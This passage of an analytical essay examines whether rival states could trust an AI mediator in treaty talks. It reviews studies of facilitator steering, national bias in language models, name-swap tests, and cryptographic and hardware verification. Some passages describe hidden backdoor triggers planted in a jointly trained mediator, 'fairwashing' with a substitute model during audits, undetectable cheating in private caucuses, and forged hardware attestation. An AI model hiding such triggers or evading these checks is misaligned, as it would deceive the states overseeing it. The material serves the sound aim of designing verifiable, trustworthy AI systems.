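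Wording can favour a state without changing the terms. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls the same military conduct a "security operation" when one country does it and an "invasion" when another does. In an AI treaty, a draft might call A's sites "not yet listed" and B's "undeclared", which would make B look guilty at the start of any later dispute.

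A mediator that summarizes the talks chooses which proposals to repeat to the delegations, and it also chooses when to speak. In Liu and colleagues' simulated negotiations, the mediator takes a turn from the parties whenever it intervenes, and one of its scores depends on how soon it speaks after agreement falls. A mediator that reacted to falling agreement might keep interrupting a blunt delegation while letting a polite one finish, even if both objected equally strongly.

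### Dividing money between charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured steering in decisions about real money. They put 879 participants into groups of three to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, group members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, chatted online for five minutes, and then divided it again. The more a group agreed, the more its choices counted towards the donations.

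One study, with 204 participants, compared facilitators based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all with minimal instructions. The other study, with 675 participants, compared two Gemini facilitators with having no facilitator. Both facilitators had prompts that would be hard to make much more procedural. One summarized the discussion and was told not to suggest allocations or add ideas of its own. The other intervened when it detected a problem, such as one person dominating, and was told not to lead, persuade or introduce ideas.

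Neither Gemini facilitator significantly increased agreement. On a 100-point scale, agreement rose by an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarizer and 26.4 with the problem-spotter. But both facilitators changed how groups divided the money. Groups with the summarizer allocated 3.8 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women than groups without a facilitator, and groups with the problem-spotter allocated 5.5 points less.

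The transcripts suggest a reason. The facilitators kept restating the splits that participants had proposed, which may have made unusual ones look more legitimate. In one round of the first study, a group was choosing between two animal charities and a charity for orphans. One participant wanted to give the orphans 20%. Another wanted to give them nothing but was happy to change. The Gemini facilitator restated both splits, and the first participant offered to go along with the second. The facilitator then proposed that split to the group and asked the members to confirm it. It also invited them to make a case for the orphans, but nobody did, and the orphans got nothing. In that study, the Gemini facilitator wrote an average of 539 words per round, while the three participants together wrote 116.

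Parisi and colleagues call their analysis of steering exploratory, because they designed the experiment to measure agreement. They made 18 comparisons, one for each pairing of nine charities and two facilitators, but the p-values for the Global Fund for Women were below 0.001, low enough to remain significant after correcting for that number. A shift in the money is not necessarily a bias, because groups without a facilitator have dominant members, and repeating a quiet member's proposal may make the result fairer. Still, the facilitators influenced the outcome despite instructions not to.

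The participants had little to fight over and only five minutes to talk. Rival delegations would probably resist a facilitator's suggestions more, but they would also talk for months and give the facilitator far more to summarize.

Most participants preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although it did not make members' shares of the conversation more equal. Parisi and colleagues also report that participants trusted the process more under the conditions in which steering occurred. The evidence for this is thin, because none of the survey questions they list is about trust, and average ratings for satisfaction and feeling heard were almost the same with and without a facilitator. But the preference for a facilitator is clear, so asking delegations whether they liked the mediator would be a poor way to detect steering.

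### A neutral mediator that suggests terms

A mediator steers more openly when it proposes a trade. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, James Hale and Jonathan Gratch had 164 people each play the seller in a dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. The two sides could bargain over a refund, the bad reviews they had given each other, and apologies. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, an untrained person mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side divided 100 points among the issues.

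The AI mediator had instructions to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement, but it suggested trade-offs about five times as often as the human mediators did, and its suggestions could be very specific. One human mediator said only that both sides would have to make some compromises. An AI mediator asked whether the buyer would post a brief apology if the seller removed a review the same day and gave 20% store credit. Store credit wasn't among the issues, so the mediator had added a new term and set its amount.

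Hale and Gratch think this implies that language models may naturally lean towards evaluative mediation. The instructions encouraged this by asking the mediator to help find deals that benefited both sides. But the human mediators had the same task, and could earn a bonus of up to $3 for doing it well. Their inexperience is a more likely explanation for the difference, as professionals would presumably have suggested more trades. A language model that classified the messages also found that the AI's served about three functions each on average, compared with about one for the humans'.

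These suggestions did not clearly produce more agreements. The talks failed in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a human and 54% with none, and these differences were not statistically significant. When the two sides had very different priorities, the AI seemed to help them find better deals than the human mediators did, although the effect on their combined score narrowly missed significance. Only the sellers' gain was significant, which might hint at a tilt toward them, but the evidence is weak because the two gains were fairly similar in size and the buyer was a machine.

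Suggesting a trade is often the most useful thing a mediator can do, and A and B would need such suggestions to get beyond (50, 50). But every suggestion includes a rate of exchange, so a mediator that makes five times as many suggestions has many more chances to steer the result.

### Bias for and against countries

A state might tolerate a mediator that sways the result at random, but not one that regularly favours its rival. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) used five tests to measure four language models' bias towards or against the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Most of the tests compared the models' answers with how the members had voted. Overall, the models were biased against China and Russia and towards the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Qwen3-30B, from the Chinese company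 Alibaba, mostly showed the same bias. It ranked the five countries on seven topics, placing China lower than the voting record implied on six topics and the United States higher on six.

The voting record is a questionable standard. Choi and colleagues based their reference ranking on votes on failed resolutions. This method counts heavily against countries that use their veto, and it puts China first on human rights, which the US government would certainly dispute. In another test, they asked the models who had vetoed a failed resolution. Three of the four models named Russia most often, but this could be a reasonable guess from Russia's history. GPT-4o-mini, an American model, named the United States most often.

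Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, investigated where such leanings come from. They gave seven models from American, French and Chinese companies short accounts of clashes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into a chatbot. Most were close to neutral beforehand. Post-training moved six of the seven towards their makers' side, meaning towards China for Chinese models and against it for Western ones. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved the furthest, from roughly neutral to the equivalent of 18-to-1 odds in China's favour. No other Chinese model ended up clearly favouring China, and one moved against it. With only seven models, the six matches could be luck.

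A Qwen model leaned against China in one test, and an earlier Qwen model leaned strongly towards it in another. The tests also used different questions, and both models are small by the standards of late 2026. A state that wanted to reject a particular mediator could probably find a test to justify doing so.

Delegations also tend to write in their own languages. The French model Mistral disfavoured France when Bladon and Bent prompted it in English and favoured it when they prompted it in French. Prompting in Chinese moved five of the seven models towards China and two away from it, and the overall effect was not statistically clear. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten prompts about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English, and 15 took inconsistent positions. The benchmark treats Taiwan as a sovereign state, so Beijing would reject its answer key. But both governments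 would object to a mediator that told the two delegations different things.

Telling a model to be neutral only partly removes its bias. When Bladon and Bent instructed Qwen 2.5 to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, its lean towards China, measured in log-odds, shrank by 56% on one question and 36% on its reverse. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that instructions to be neutral and unbiased did very little to reduce bias in ChatGPT and Gemini.

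### Swapping the names

Developers can check for this kind of bias by swapping the parties' names and roles and comparing the results. Abboud and colleagues tested seven models from the United States, Europe and China this way. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law at another's expense, and ran each pair of countries with each one as violator and as victim. The models had to classify the act, rate its severity, and argue for each side. A separate model then scored, from 0 to 15, how unequally each pair of answers treated the two countries.

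Two long answers always differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues also swapped the names in control pairs, which were either invented countries or countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about the controls. The researchers also tried rewording the opening sentence without swapping anything. Swapping the names raised the score by 1.24 points more than rewording did for the rival countries, and by 0.57 more for the controls. China and Taiwan, and Russia and Ukraine, had the highest scores.

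Part of the inequality came from models accepting a scenario for one country and disputing it for the other. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22.3% of the rival pairs. The test cannot distinguish favouritism from a judgement that one country is less likely to behave as described, or from a safety rule about certain countries.

Developers could test a mediator for treaty talks by replaying simulated negotiations with the states' names exchanged and everything else unchanged. The mediator would fail if a state with A's preferences got 70 points under one name and 60 under the other. Passing would be less informative, because the test only detects bias that depends on a state's name. A mediator that always asked for 7% of the chip issue in return for 10% of the inspection issue would pass, even though it would favour whichever state cared more about inspections. A facilitator that repeated every extreme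 proposal would also pass, even though this helps the state that makes them.

Real states are also hard to interchange. If only one of them can make advanced chips, swapping their names creates a scenario that contradicts the model's training data. The tests by Abboud and colleagues were in English and looked at single answers, while real talks would involve at least two languages and thousands of messages.

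Removing the countries' names doesn't prevent bias. When Bladon and Bent tested Qwen 2.5 on invented countries, it rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest. A model reading a draft treaty on chips and computing sites would have far better clues to each country's identity than an invented name provides.

### Using several models

The states could instead have several models write drafts, so that neither has to rely on a model made by the other's companies. This works well if the models have different biases, because the biases partly cancel out. If the models share a bias, they will agree on a tilted draft, and their agreement will make it look more impartial than it is. Choi and colleagues found much the same overall lean in models from three countries. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that ten Chinese and ten American models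 all answered two surveys of moral and social values more like American people than like Chinese people, and that prompting them in Chinese made only a slight difference. Answers to a values survey may not predict how a model would draft an inspection clause, but China could reasonably ask for evidence that they don't.

Someone also has to combine the drafts. Suppose one model proposes the treaty worth 74.5 points to A and 51 to B, and another proposes the one worth 52.5 and 70. Averaging the terms gives A 63.5 and B 60.5, although a different treaty would raise B to 63.7 and leave A at 63.5. If the states choose between the drafts instead, A will want the first and B the second.

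### Letting the states write the edits

The mediator has less influence if the states write the edits themselves and it only checks that neither objects. But its rules for editing still affect the result. Suppose A and B know each other's preferences, and each accepts any edit that leaves it no worse off. If edits can be any size, the state that goes first takes the whole gain, so the talks end at (75, 50) if A starts and (50, 71.4) if B does.

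To prevent this, the mediator might have the states take turns and limit each edit to 10% of either issue. They would then finish with 65 points for A and 62.9 for B. If the mediator lowered the limit for chips to 5%, perhaps because chips are sensitive, they would finish with 68.75 for A and 60.7 for B. With the even split as the starting point, the first result is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second is the Nash solution. A limit that seems like a minor procedural detail can therefore determine which of the two fairness rules the result satisfies.

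The mediator still controls the agenda, the summaries and the timing. Attested code and logs could show that it followed its rules, but not that the rules were even-handed.

### Reading preferences from prose

A mediator that calculates a settlement has a similar weakness if it infers the states' preferences from what they write. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested how well three models reported political parties' positions from supplied texts. For the 2025 German election, the models averaged 97% when the text was clear, 85% when it was vague and 80% when it contained a contradiction. When passages contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash often adopted whichever came first. When the text didn't cover an issue, Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always acknowledged this, but sometimes then answered from memory.

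A government's instructions are likely to be vague and contradictory, because committees write them. If a model fills the gaps with what it learned about the country in training, it will calculate a settlement based on that information, which may be wrong or out of date.

Peters and colleagues also found that the models toned down strong political language, most of all that of the AfD, a far-right German party. Replacing the parties' names with neutral labels reduced the problem. In a treaty calculation, toning down could benefit the party whose concern is played down. Suppose the mediator understates A's concern about inspections and records 60 points for inspections and 40 for chips, instead of 70 and 30. A now appears harder to satisfy, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it the whole inspection issue. That is actually worth 70 points to A, which would have received 63.6 under a correct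 record, while B's payoff falls from 63.6 to 60. The Nash solution would stay at (70, 60) despite the mistake. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, A would have no reason to correct the record, and B could not correct it without knowing A's real priorities.

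## What rival states could verify

If a mediator misreads A's instructions, B can lose points without noticing. A suspicious government would worry about deliberate misreadings as well as accidental ones. Before accepting an AI mediator, it would want to know how much of the mediator's work it could check.

If an AI mediator computes a settlement, the states would need to check that it applied the agreed rule, used the preferences they submitted, and did the arithmetic correctly. If they described their preferences in prose, they would also need to check that it turned the prose into numbers without bias. If the mediator only runs a procedure, they would need to check that it followed the agreed steps, gave both states equal access, leaked nothing they said in confidence, and drafted even-handedly.

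Rival states could check most of these claims with much less work than the mediation itself takes, and without relying on the mediator's honesty. They have no such check for the two tasks that call for a language model, which are reading prose without bias and drafting even-handedly.

### Checking the Nash product

If the mediator proposes the treaty worth 70 points to A and 60 to B, either state can confirm by hand that it maximizes the Nash product. The frontier consists of two straight segments that meet at (70, 60), so the state only has to show that the product falls in both directions from that point.

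- From (70, 60) to (100, 0), the product is u(200 − 2u). This peaks at u = 50, so it falls all the way from 70 to 100.
- From (70, 60) to (0, 100), the product is u(100 − 4u/7). This peaks at u = 87.5, so it falls all the way from 70 down to 0.

The product of the two payoffs is 4,200 at the bend. Moving A's payoff by one point lowers the product to 4,118 at (71, 58) or to about 4,179 at (69, 60.6).

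A treaty with 100 issues could have a frontier with 100 segments, but a state would only need to test the ones next to the proposal, because the feasible set is convex and the product can't rise again once it has begun to fall. The state can also check each issue by dividing the points each side puts on it by that side's total payoff. The issue should go to the side with the larger result. For inspections, that is 70/70 = 1 for A and 40/60, or about 0.67, for B. For chips, it is 30/70, or about 0.43, for A and 60/60 = 1 for B.

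However, the test assumes the points are correct. Suppose the mediator had misread A's instructions and recorded 40 points for inspections and 60 for chips, the same as B's. The states would then seem to have the same priorities, and splitting each issue in half would maximize the product at 2,500. The test would confirm this, since moving a point either way gives 49 × 51 = 2,499. Under A's true preferences, A could have had 70 points and B 60, but checking the arithmetic would not reveal this.

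A could catch this mistake if the mediator showed A the recorded points before calculating, though A might not report a mistake that helped it. This check can show that the mediator used the points A submitted, but not that A was honest in submitting them.

### Keeping the points secret

To run the test, B needs to know A's points, which A would rather hide. Even announcing the payoffs reveals those points. If a treaty gives A its way on inspections and nothing else, and the mediator announces that this is worth 70 to A, then B knows that A's points are 70 and 30. Rerunning open code is the simplest check, but it only works for states willing to show each other their inputs, and others would need cryptography.

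With secure multi-party computation, the states exchange encrypted messages to work out the treaty together, and nobody sees both sets of points. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, mention a Danish auction of allowances for growing sugar beets as a real application of this research. Computing the Nash solution for a few dozen issues should be a small enough calculation for this method. The method relies on certain mathematical problems being hard or on the participants not colluding. Canetti and colleagues point out that it also gives participants extra moves, which create new ways to cheat. For instance, a state might stop cooperating after it sees the result but before its rival does.

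If the states are willing to show a mediator their points, the mediator can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Canetti and colleagues designed such proofs for sellers who want to commit to a secret price. They tell the story of Goethe, who offered a publisher a poem at a secret minimum price and entrusted the price to his lawyer, who leaked it. The publisher could then bid exactly that much.

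To replace the lawyer, the seller writes the price in binary and hides each digit separately, using three public numbers: a large prime q and two randomly chosen numbers, g and h. For a 0, the seller picks a secret random exponent ρ and publishes the remainder when g^ρ is divided by q. For a 1, the seller uses h in place of g. Either base could have produced the published number, so the buyer learns nothing about the digit from it. To pass off a 0 as a 1 later, the seller would need to know which power of g gives h, and no ordinary computer can find this in a reasonable time if q is large enough. A large quantum computer could, so states would want a newer scheme. After the buyer bids, the seller announces whether there is a sale and proves that the answer follows from the hidden price. A smartwatch could do the calculations in these simple examples.

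The rule for selecting a treaty would be public. Each state would commit to its points and reveal them only to the mediator. The mediator would then publish the treaty, with a proof that applying the rule to the committed points produces it.

Canetti and colleagues' method can also prove that someone drew lots honestly, without revealing the odds. This would help the mediator studied by Hörner and colleagues, which must sometimes abandon talks at random, because a state whose talks had collapsed could confirm that nobody rigged the draw. What the states told the mediator would also have to stay secret. An earlier version of Canetti and colleagues' paper covered this, but with the same strategic weaknesses as multi-party computation.

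All these methods require an exact statement to prove, and Canetti and colleagues identify the lack of one as a main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs in practice. A mediator could use these methods to prove that a treaty maximizes the Nash product for the committed points, but it could prove that a draft is even-handed only if the states first agreed on a definition.

### When each state sees only its own messages

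Without such proofs, a mediator that meets the states separately can cheat in ways that neither would notice. The economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li studied this problem in auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the auctioneer can invent a bid just below the winner's. Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer has no incentive to break the rules in ways that no individual bidder could detect. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) summarizes their main result: no sealed-bid auction of a single item can at once be credible, maximize revenue and make honest bidding the best strategy. An open auction with rising bids can do all three.

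*Multi-item Non-truthful Auctions Achieve Good Revenue* (2020) gives the formal definition of an undetectable deviation, which requires that what each bidder sees be consistent with an honest auctioneer and some possible set of bids by the others. A dishonest mediator can easily meet this condition. Suppose A and B agree on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and submit their points in private. An honest mediator would give each a payoff of 63.6. A mediator that favoured A could award it the whole inspection issue, giving A 70 and B 60. B would believe this was the honest result if it thought A had put 60 points on inspections and 40 on chips, and A would believe the same if it thought B had put 30 on inspections and 70 on chips. They would discover the fraud only by comparing their points.

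Credibility depends on incentives, and auctioneers are fairly predictable because they want money. States would not know the goals of an AI mediator or of anyone who had tampered with it. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) extends the theory to auctioneers with private information, which is closer to this situation. But the states would do better to choose a process that gives the mediator few ways to deviate undetected than to guess at those goals.

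A procedure of alternating drafts is easy to verify. If each state signs its drafts digitally, the other can tell whether the mediator has changed a word. Software can enforce the remaining steps. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a program that sits between two negotiating AI agents and checks every message against the agreed rules. It returns any message that breaks one, such as a bid revealed too early or an offer that refers to a deadline that has passed. To enforce a different procedure, developers only have to supply a new file of rules. Each state could run its own copy of such a program to check that the mediator had followed the steps.

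### Proving which model wrote the text

Checking a language model by rerunning it is hard because the same input can produce different text. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding depends on the hardware's software and on how many requests it is processing together. A small difference in rounding can change one word, which can change everything after it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, so that the same input and random seed always produce exactly the same text.

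Sable also produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular text, and a state can check this proof without running the model. Such proofs have become much more practical. Solberg notes that zkGPT, a system from 2025, takes about 22 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In November 2026, Sable took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a run of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) by a model with 32 billion parameters. The proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents for a request of this size. At that rate, proving ten million tokens of mediation would cost about $156, which a foreign ministry could easily afford.

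The conversion is a bigger drawback than the price. The whole-number version of that model gave the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. For two other models, conversion lowered scores on standard tests by less than two percentage points. States would have to test the converted model itself for bias, because results for the original might not apply to it. Sable's proofs also reveal some of the model's internal calculations, so they are better suited to drafts that both states will read anyway than to private meetings.

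Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a rival system, FlashProve, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve keeps the model's parameters secret and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. By default, each proof covers a single token. The models these systems have handled are well behind the best models of late 2026, so a state that insists on proof has to accept a less capable mediator.

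Faster checks give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduced proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the calculation. The server commits to every intermediate value. The client then picks an output at random and follows a random path back to the input, confirming at each step that the value follows from the ones before it. In the paper's experiments, this caught every server that used a model with very different behaviour. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes another fast method, which adds about 1% to the running time of a 13-billion-parameter model. But a model altered to favour A would probably match the original on almost everything, so a check designed to spot very different models could easily miss it.

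Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol that uses two servers and works if at least one is honest. If the servers return different results, the protocol repeatedly halves the disputed part of the calculation until it isolates one small step, which the client can check directly. Finding an error among a trillion steps would take about 40 halvings. This seems well suited to rivals, because A and B could each run one of the servers and trust its own. Both servers would need access to everything given to the model, so this protocol also works only for drafts the two states share, not for information they keep secret from each other.

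### Attested hardware

For private meetings, the most practical tool is a trusted execution environment, hardware that runs code in isolation and can attest which code is running. A state sends the machine a fresh random number. The hardware calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the software, and signs it together with the random number, using a secret key it protects. The state then checks that the fingerprint matches that of the software it approved, and that the signed number is the one it sent, which shows that the answer is new.

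Running a model in secure hardware takes little extra time. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites benchmarks in which it added less than 7%, and the paper's own attestations added less than 0.2%. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a study of AI-mediated negotiation and disclosure, gives the same 7% limit for Nvidia's chips. Secure multi-party computation is far slower. It takes about five minutes per token for a seven-billion-parameter language model, so a 1,000-token clause would take about three and a half days.

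The states have to trust the hardware and whoever has access to it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, cheap device that someone with access to a server can install in minutes. The device makes the server use outdated data undetected, and on one of Intel's platforms the researchers used it to forge the attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attestation checks the software but not the machine's location, so an attacker can silently redirect a state's connection to a compromised machine. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

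If the server stood on A's territory, B would have to assume that A's engineers had opened it. Rivals would probably want it in a third country, under joint guard. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technical checks that are not ready yet. A single server is also much easier to guard than a country's data centres. Choosing a manufacturer is harder because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China would be relying on hardware from firms under its rival's jurisdiction.

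The states could run a whole-number version of the mediator on two machines, one with American chips and one with Chinese chips, and accept only text that both produced. Neither manufacturer could then alter the text unnoticed. But two machines could leak secrets instead of one.

### A language model as the trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model where people would otherwise need a trusted intermediary. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, the inputs it may receive and the outputs it may give. The model must keep no memory of what it reads, and the parties must be able to verify that it runs as agreed. In an extreme version, inspectors would X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints and put it in a cage that blocks radio signals.

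The states could limit such a mediator to yes-or-no answers, such as whether any treaty would satisfy both. Even these answers leak information if the states can ask repeatedly. If B can test one offer after another on a 100-point scale, it needs only seven answers to find the least A would accept to within one point. The mediator would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

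Longer answers leak much more. Duddu and He ran three small language models inside trusted hardware and tried to extract private details from a document with adversarial questions. Without further protection, the models repeated the details word for word in 57% to 100% of cases. Extra training and a separate model that screened the answers reduced the rate to about 1%. But Duddu and He counted only details that an automatic detector of personal information had flagged, so the real rate may be higher. A negotiator's secret is often a priority, such as caring more about inspections than chips, which a detector of names and places would not flag.

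Shumailov and colleagues accept that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. Human language is too imprecise to define exactly what the model should compute, so nobody can prove that it computed the right thing. They also assume that somebody has already vetted the model for backdoors. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right only 35% of the time when it checked solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle itself, but it was better at writing code to check them. Models have improved a lot since then, but it would still be sensible for the model to read the states' instructions and for ordinary code to calculate the treaty, because the states can check the code.

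Attestation shows which model ran, but it doesn't show that the model is impartial, because a model that favours A also produces a valid attestation. Anchuri and colleagues warn about "fairwashing", in which a provider gives its users a biased model but substitutes an unbiased one during an audit. Attestation lets a state confirm that the model running the talks is the one that passed the state's own tests, such as swapping the parties' names and roles. The fingerprint has to cover the model's instructions too, since one added sentence could bias every draft.

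### Training or inspecting the mediator together

Rivals could train a model together instead of choosing between each other's. They would jointly approve the data and code and keep the finished model in joint custody. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that states developing verification tools together could hide backdoors in them, and the same applies to a mediator. One side might slip in training examples that teach the model to give way whenever a delegation uses a particular phrase. The other side's experts would have to find those examples among billions of documents.

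A proof of training could show that a model was trained on the agreed data. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical method for verifying training exists, so rules on training compute depend on developers' own reports. Research is making progress on smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) timed a zero-knowledge approach on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to a model's parameters took 124 to 142 seconds per billion, and the proof for a 512-token challenge took 130.6 seconds on the largest model. Even when such proofs work at full scale, they will not show that the agreed data was harmless.

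Inspecting a finished model is easier to arrange but reveals little, because experts cannot predict its behavior by reading its parameters. They would learn more from testing it on scenarios that the other side had not seen, but a hidden trigger could still go undetected if nobody tried the phrase that activates it. By contrast, a program that calculates the Nash solution might have 100 lines, and both states' experts could read all of them.

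*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, examines how states can combine verification methods to cover each other's weaknesses without creating new ones. For a mediator, this would mean giving the language model little of the work and surrounding it with exact checks that are easy to run.

### Private meetings and full logs

Mediators often hold caucuses, private meetings with one party at a time. These are useful only if the other party doesn't find out what was said. A complete log would let state B check whether the mediator had pressed B harder than state A, but it would also show B everything A had confided.

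At the other extreme, *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes negotiations in trusted hardware that deletes the messages if the parties fail to agree. This protects a state that has revealed a lot, but it also destroys any evidence that the mediator tilted the talks, which a state is most likely to want after they have failed.

A sealed log is a reasonable compromise. The mediator publishes a hash of each message as it goes, which fixes the content and order without revealing either side's words. Each state keeps the record of its own meetings and can check it against the hashes. Simple totals would reveal the worst inequalities of access. If A had 40 private sessions and B had 12, B could complain without knowing what was said in them. But totals also leak information about the talks. If the mediator spends all night with A after B makes an offer, B will guess that the offer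 was tempting.

The states could agree to open the log after several years, but the treaty would have been in force for most of that time. They could also have a second attested model read the log and answer a few fixed questions. Shumailov and colleagues suggest something similar for regulators: a model that reads a company's code and may answer only yes or no. The states would then have to trust the auditing model's judgement. That is still an improvement, because developers can test a model with such a narrow task much more thoroughly than one that drafts treaties.

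Even with a complete log, the states could not tell whether the mediator drafted even-handedly. Each state can confirm that it gains from an edit, but whether a different rate of exchange would have been fairer depends on both states' points and on what they mean by fair. If the states required swaps of equal percentages, anyone could check every edit. But that requirement leads to (70, 60), so in adopting it the states would have chosen a settlement rule.

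| Approach | Claim | Check | Remaining trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed settlement | It applied the agreed rule | Rerun the open code or check a zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, if the points are secret |
| Computed settlement | It used the submitted preferences | Compare them with each state's commitment | The other state's honesty |
| Computed settlement | Its arithmetic is right | Test the neighbouring segments of the frontier | None, if the points are right |
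| Computed settlement | It read prose without bias | Each state confirms its own points | The model's reading of the other state's text |
| Procedure | It followed the steps | Signed drafts and rule-checking software | Whether the rules themselves are even-handed |
| Procedure | It gave equal access | Totals of sessions, words and waiting times | Whether equal time meant equal help |
| Procedure | It leaked nothing | Attested hardware and limits on output | The chip maker, the guards and the model's discretion |
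| Procedure | It drafted even-handedly | Bias tests, with attestation that the same model ran | The model's judgement |

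## What experiments show about perceived fairness

Even if both states verified everything they could about an AI mediator, their legislators and voters might still call the treaty unfair. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what makes people accept a decision that goes against them. More recently, researchers have tested whether it matters that an algorithm made the decision.

### Control over the process and over the decision

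John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, argued that people judge a procedure by how much control it gives them. Process control is influence over what the decision-maker considers, such as the evidence and the rules for interpreting it. Decision control is influence over the decision itself. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) calls decision control "outcome control" and defines it as the ability to appeal or modify a decision after it is made.

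Research in this tradition found that people with more control of either kind think the result is fairer, and that they can accept even a bad result if they consider the procedure fair. Voice, the chance to express one's views, also helps, partly because a party that presents its own evidence is more likely to win. But voice makes a decision seem fairer even when people speak after it is final. Researchers think this is partly because being heard shows people that the decision-maker respects them. This could help a mediator, but it also means that a mediator could make a state feel fairly treated by listening patiently to its complaints without ever intending to act on them.

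States can veto the outcome with either kind of AI mediator. With a single negotiating text, they can also keep influencing the terms. With a computed settlement, once they have agreed on a rule and submitted their preferences, they can only accept or refuse the result. Thibaut and Walker's theory therefore predicts that people will find the single text fairer, even if both methods lead to the same treaty.

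### Dividing chores by algorithm or by discussion

The closest direct comparison comes from *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (Lee and Baykal, 2017), which used Spliddit, a website created at Carnegie Mellon University that divides things with provably fair algorithms. When it divides chores, for example, each person should consider their own workload equal to everyone else's, and no other division could help one person without hurting another.

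In the first study, 55 people in 20 groups divided the rent or chores of an imaginary shared home, real snacks, or the credit for a guessing game with a $10 reward. About half could discuss their preferences before entering them privately. Participants rated the results at about 5 on average on a seven-point scale, or "somewhat fair". But 30% rated their own share at 4 or below, and 36% rated the group's division that low. Lee and Baykal describe these ratings as "less than fair". However, 4 is the midpoint of the scale, so some of these participants may have been neutral.

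About two-thirds of the participants thought a fair division had to be even in money or quantity, whatever each person wanted. One was pleased to have received more than the others but still called the division unfair. Some would have given way to a person with a good reason for wanting something, but the software didn't prompt for reasons. Putting preferences into numbers also caused problems. Some people entered extreme values, implying, for example, that they would rather cook ten times than dust once. Others misstated their preferences to get what they wanted or to help someone else.

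Nine participants thought Spliddit was fairer because it was objective, and 14 saw it as a useful go-between in awkward situations. One pointed out that nobody would want to tell someone else they had done less work. Rival states probably need a go-between more than strangers sharing snacks do.

In the second study, 103 people in 33 groups divided chores and then did them in a kitchen laboratory. The chores included washing 11 dishes, mopping the floor and sorting scattered academic papers. Sixteen groups used Spliddit without discussion, and 17 had up to ten minutes to agree on a division. People who had talked rated the fairness of their own chores at 6 on average, compared with 4.76 for people who had used Spliddit. The gap was wider when they rated the division for the whole group.

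For the group's division, the gap was large among people who tended to lead discussions and small among those with less influence in groups. For people's own chores, the gap seemed to grow with their knowledge of programming, though this effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Lee and Baykal had predicted the opposite. They suggest that programmers may have known more about the limitations of algorithms, or expected to control the result through their inputs and been disappointed. If that is right, a state's technical experts may not be the easiest people to persuade.

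In interviews, participants who had discussed the division often said it was fair because people had agreed to it. One had a hard task but blamed nobody, having volunteered for it. Groups could also choose their own standard of fairness. Many considered skill, and one participant who had worked in kitchens chose to make the lemonade.

These ratings don't show that discussion was more impartial. One participant described taking the lead, gaining credibility and so getting first pick of the chores. An outsider might well think Spliddit would have been fairer to the rest of that group. People using Spliddit also could not refuse or amend its division, or learn what the others wanted, which made it more like an arbitrator who holds no hearing than like a mediator. Some of the gap may therefore reflect their lack of control rather than a dislike of algorithms.

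### Letting groups change the algorithm's division

Lee and colleagues went on to test whether explanations and control would help. They had 71 people in 23 groups divide food that they could take home. For this task, Spliddit in effect applied the Nash solution. The participants rated its fairness after each of three stages:

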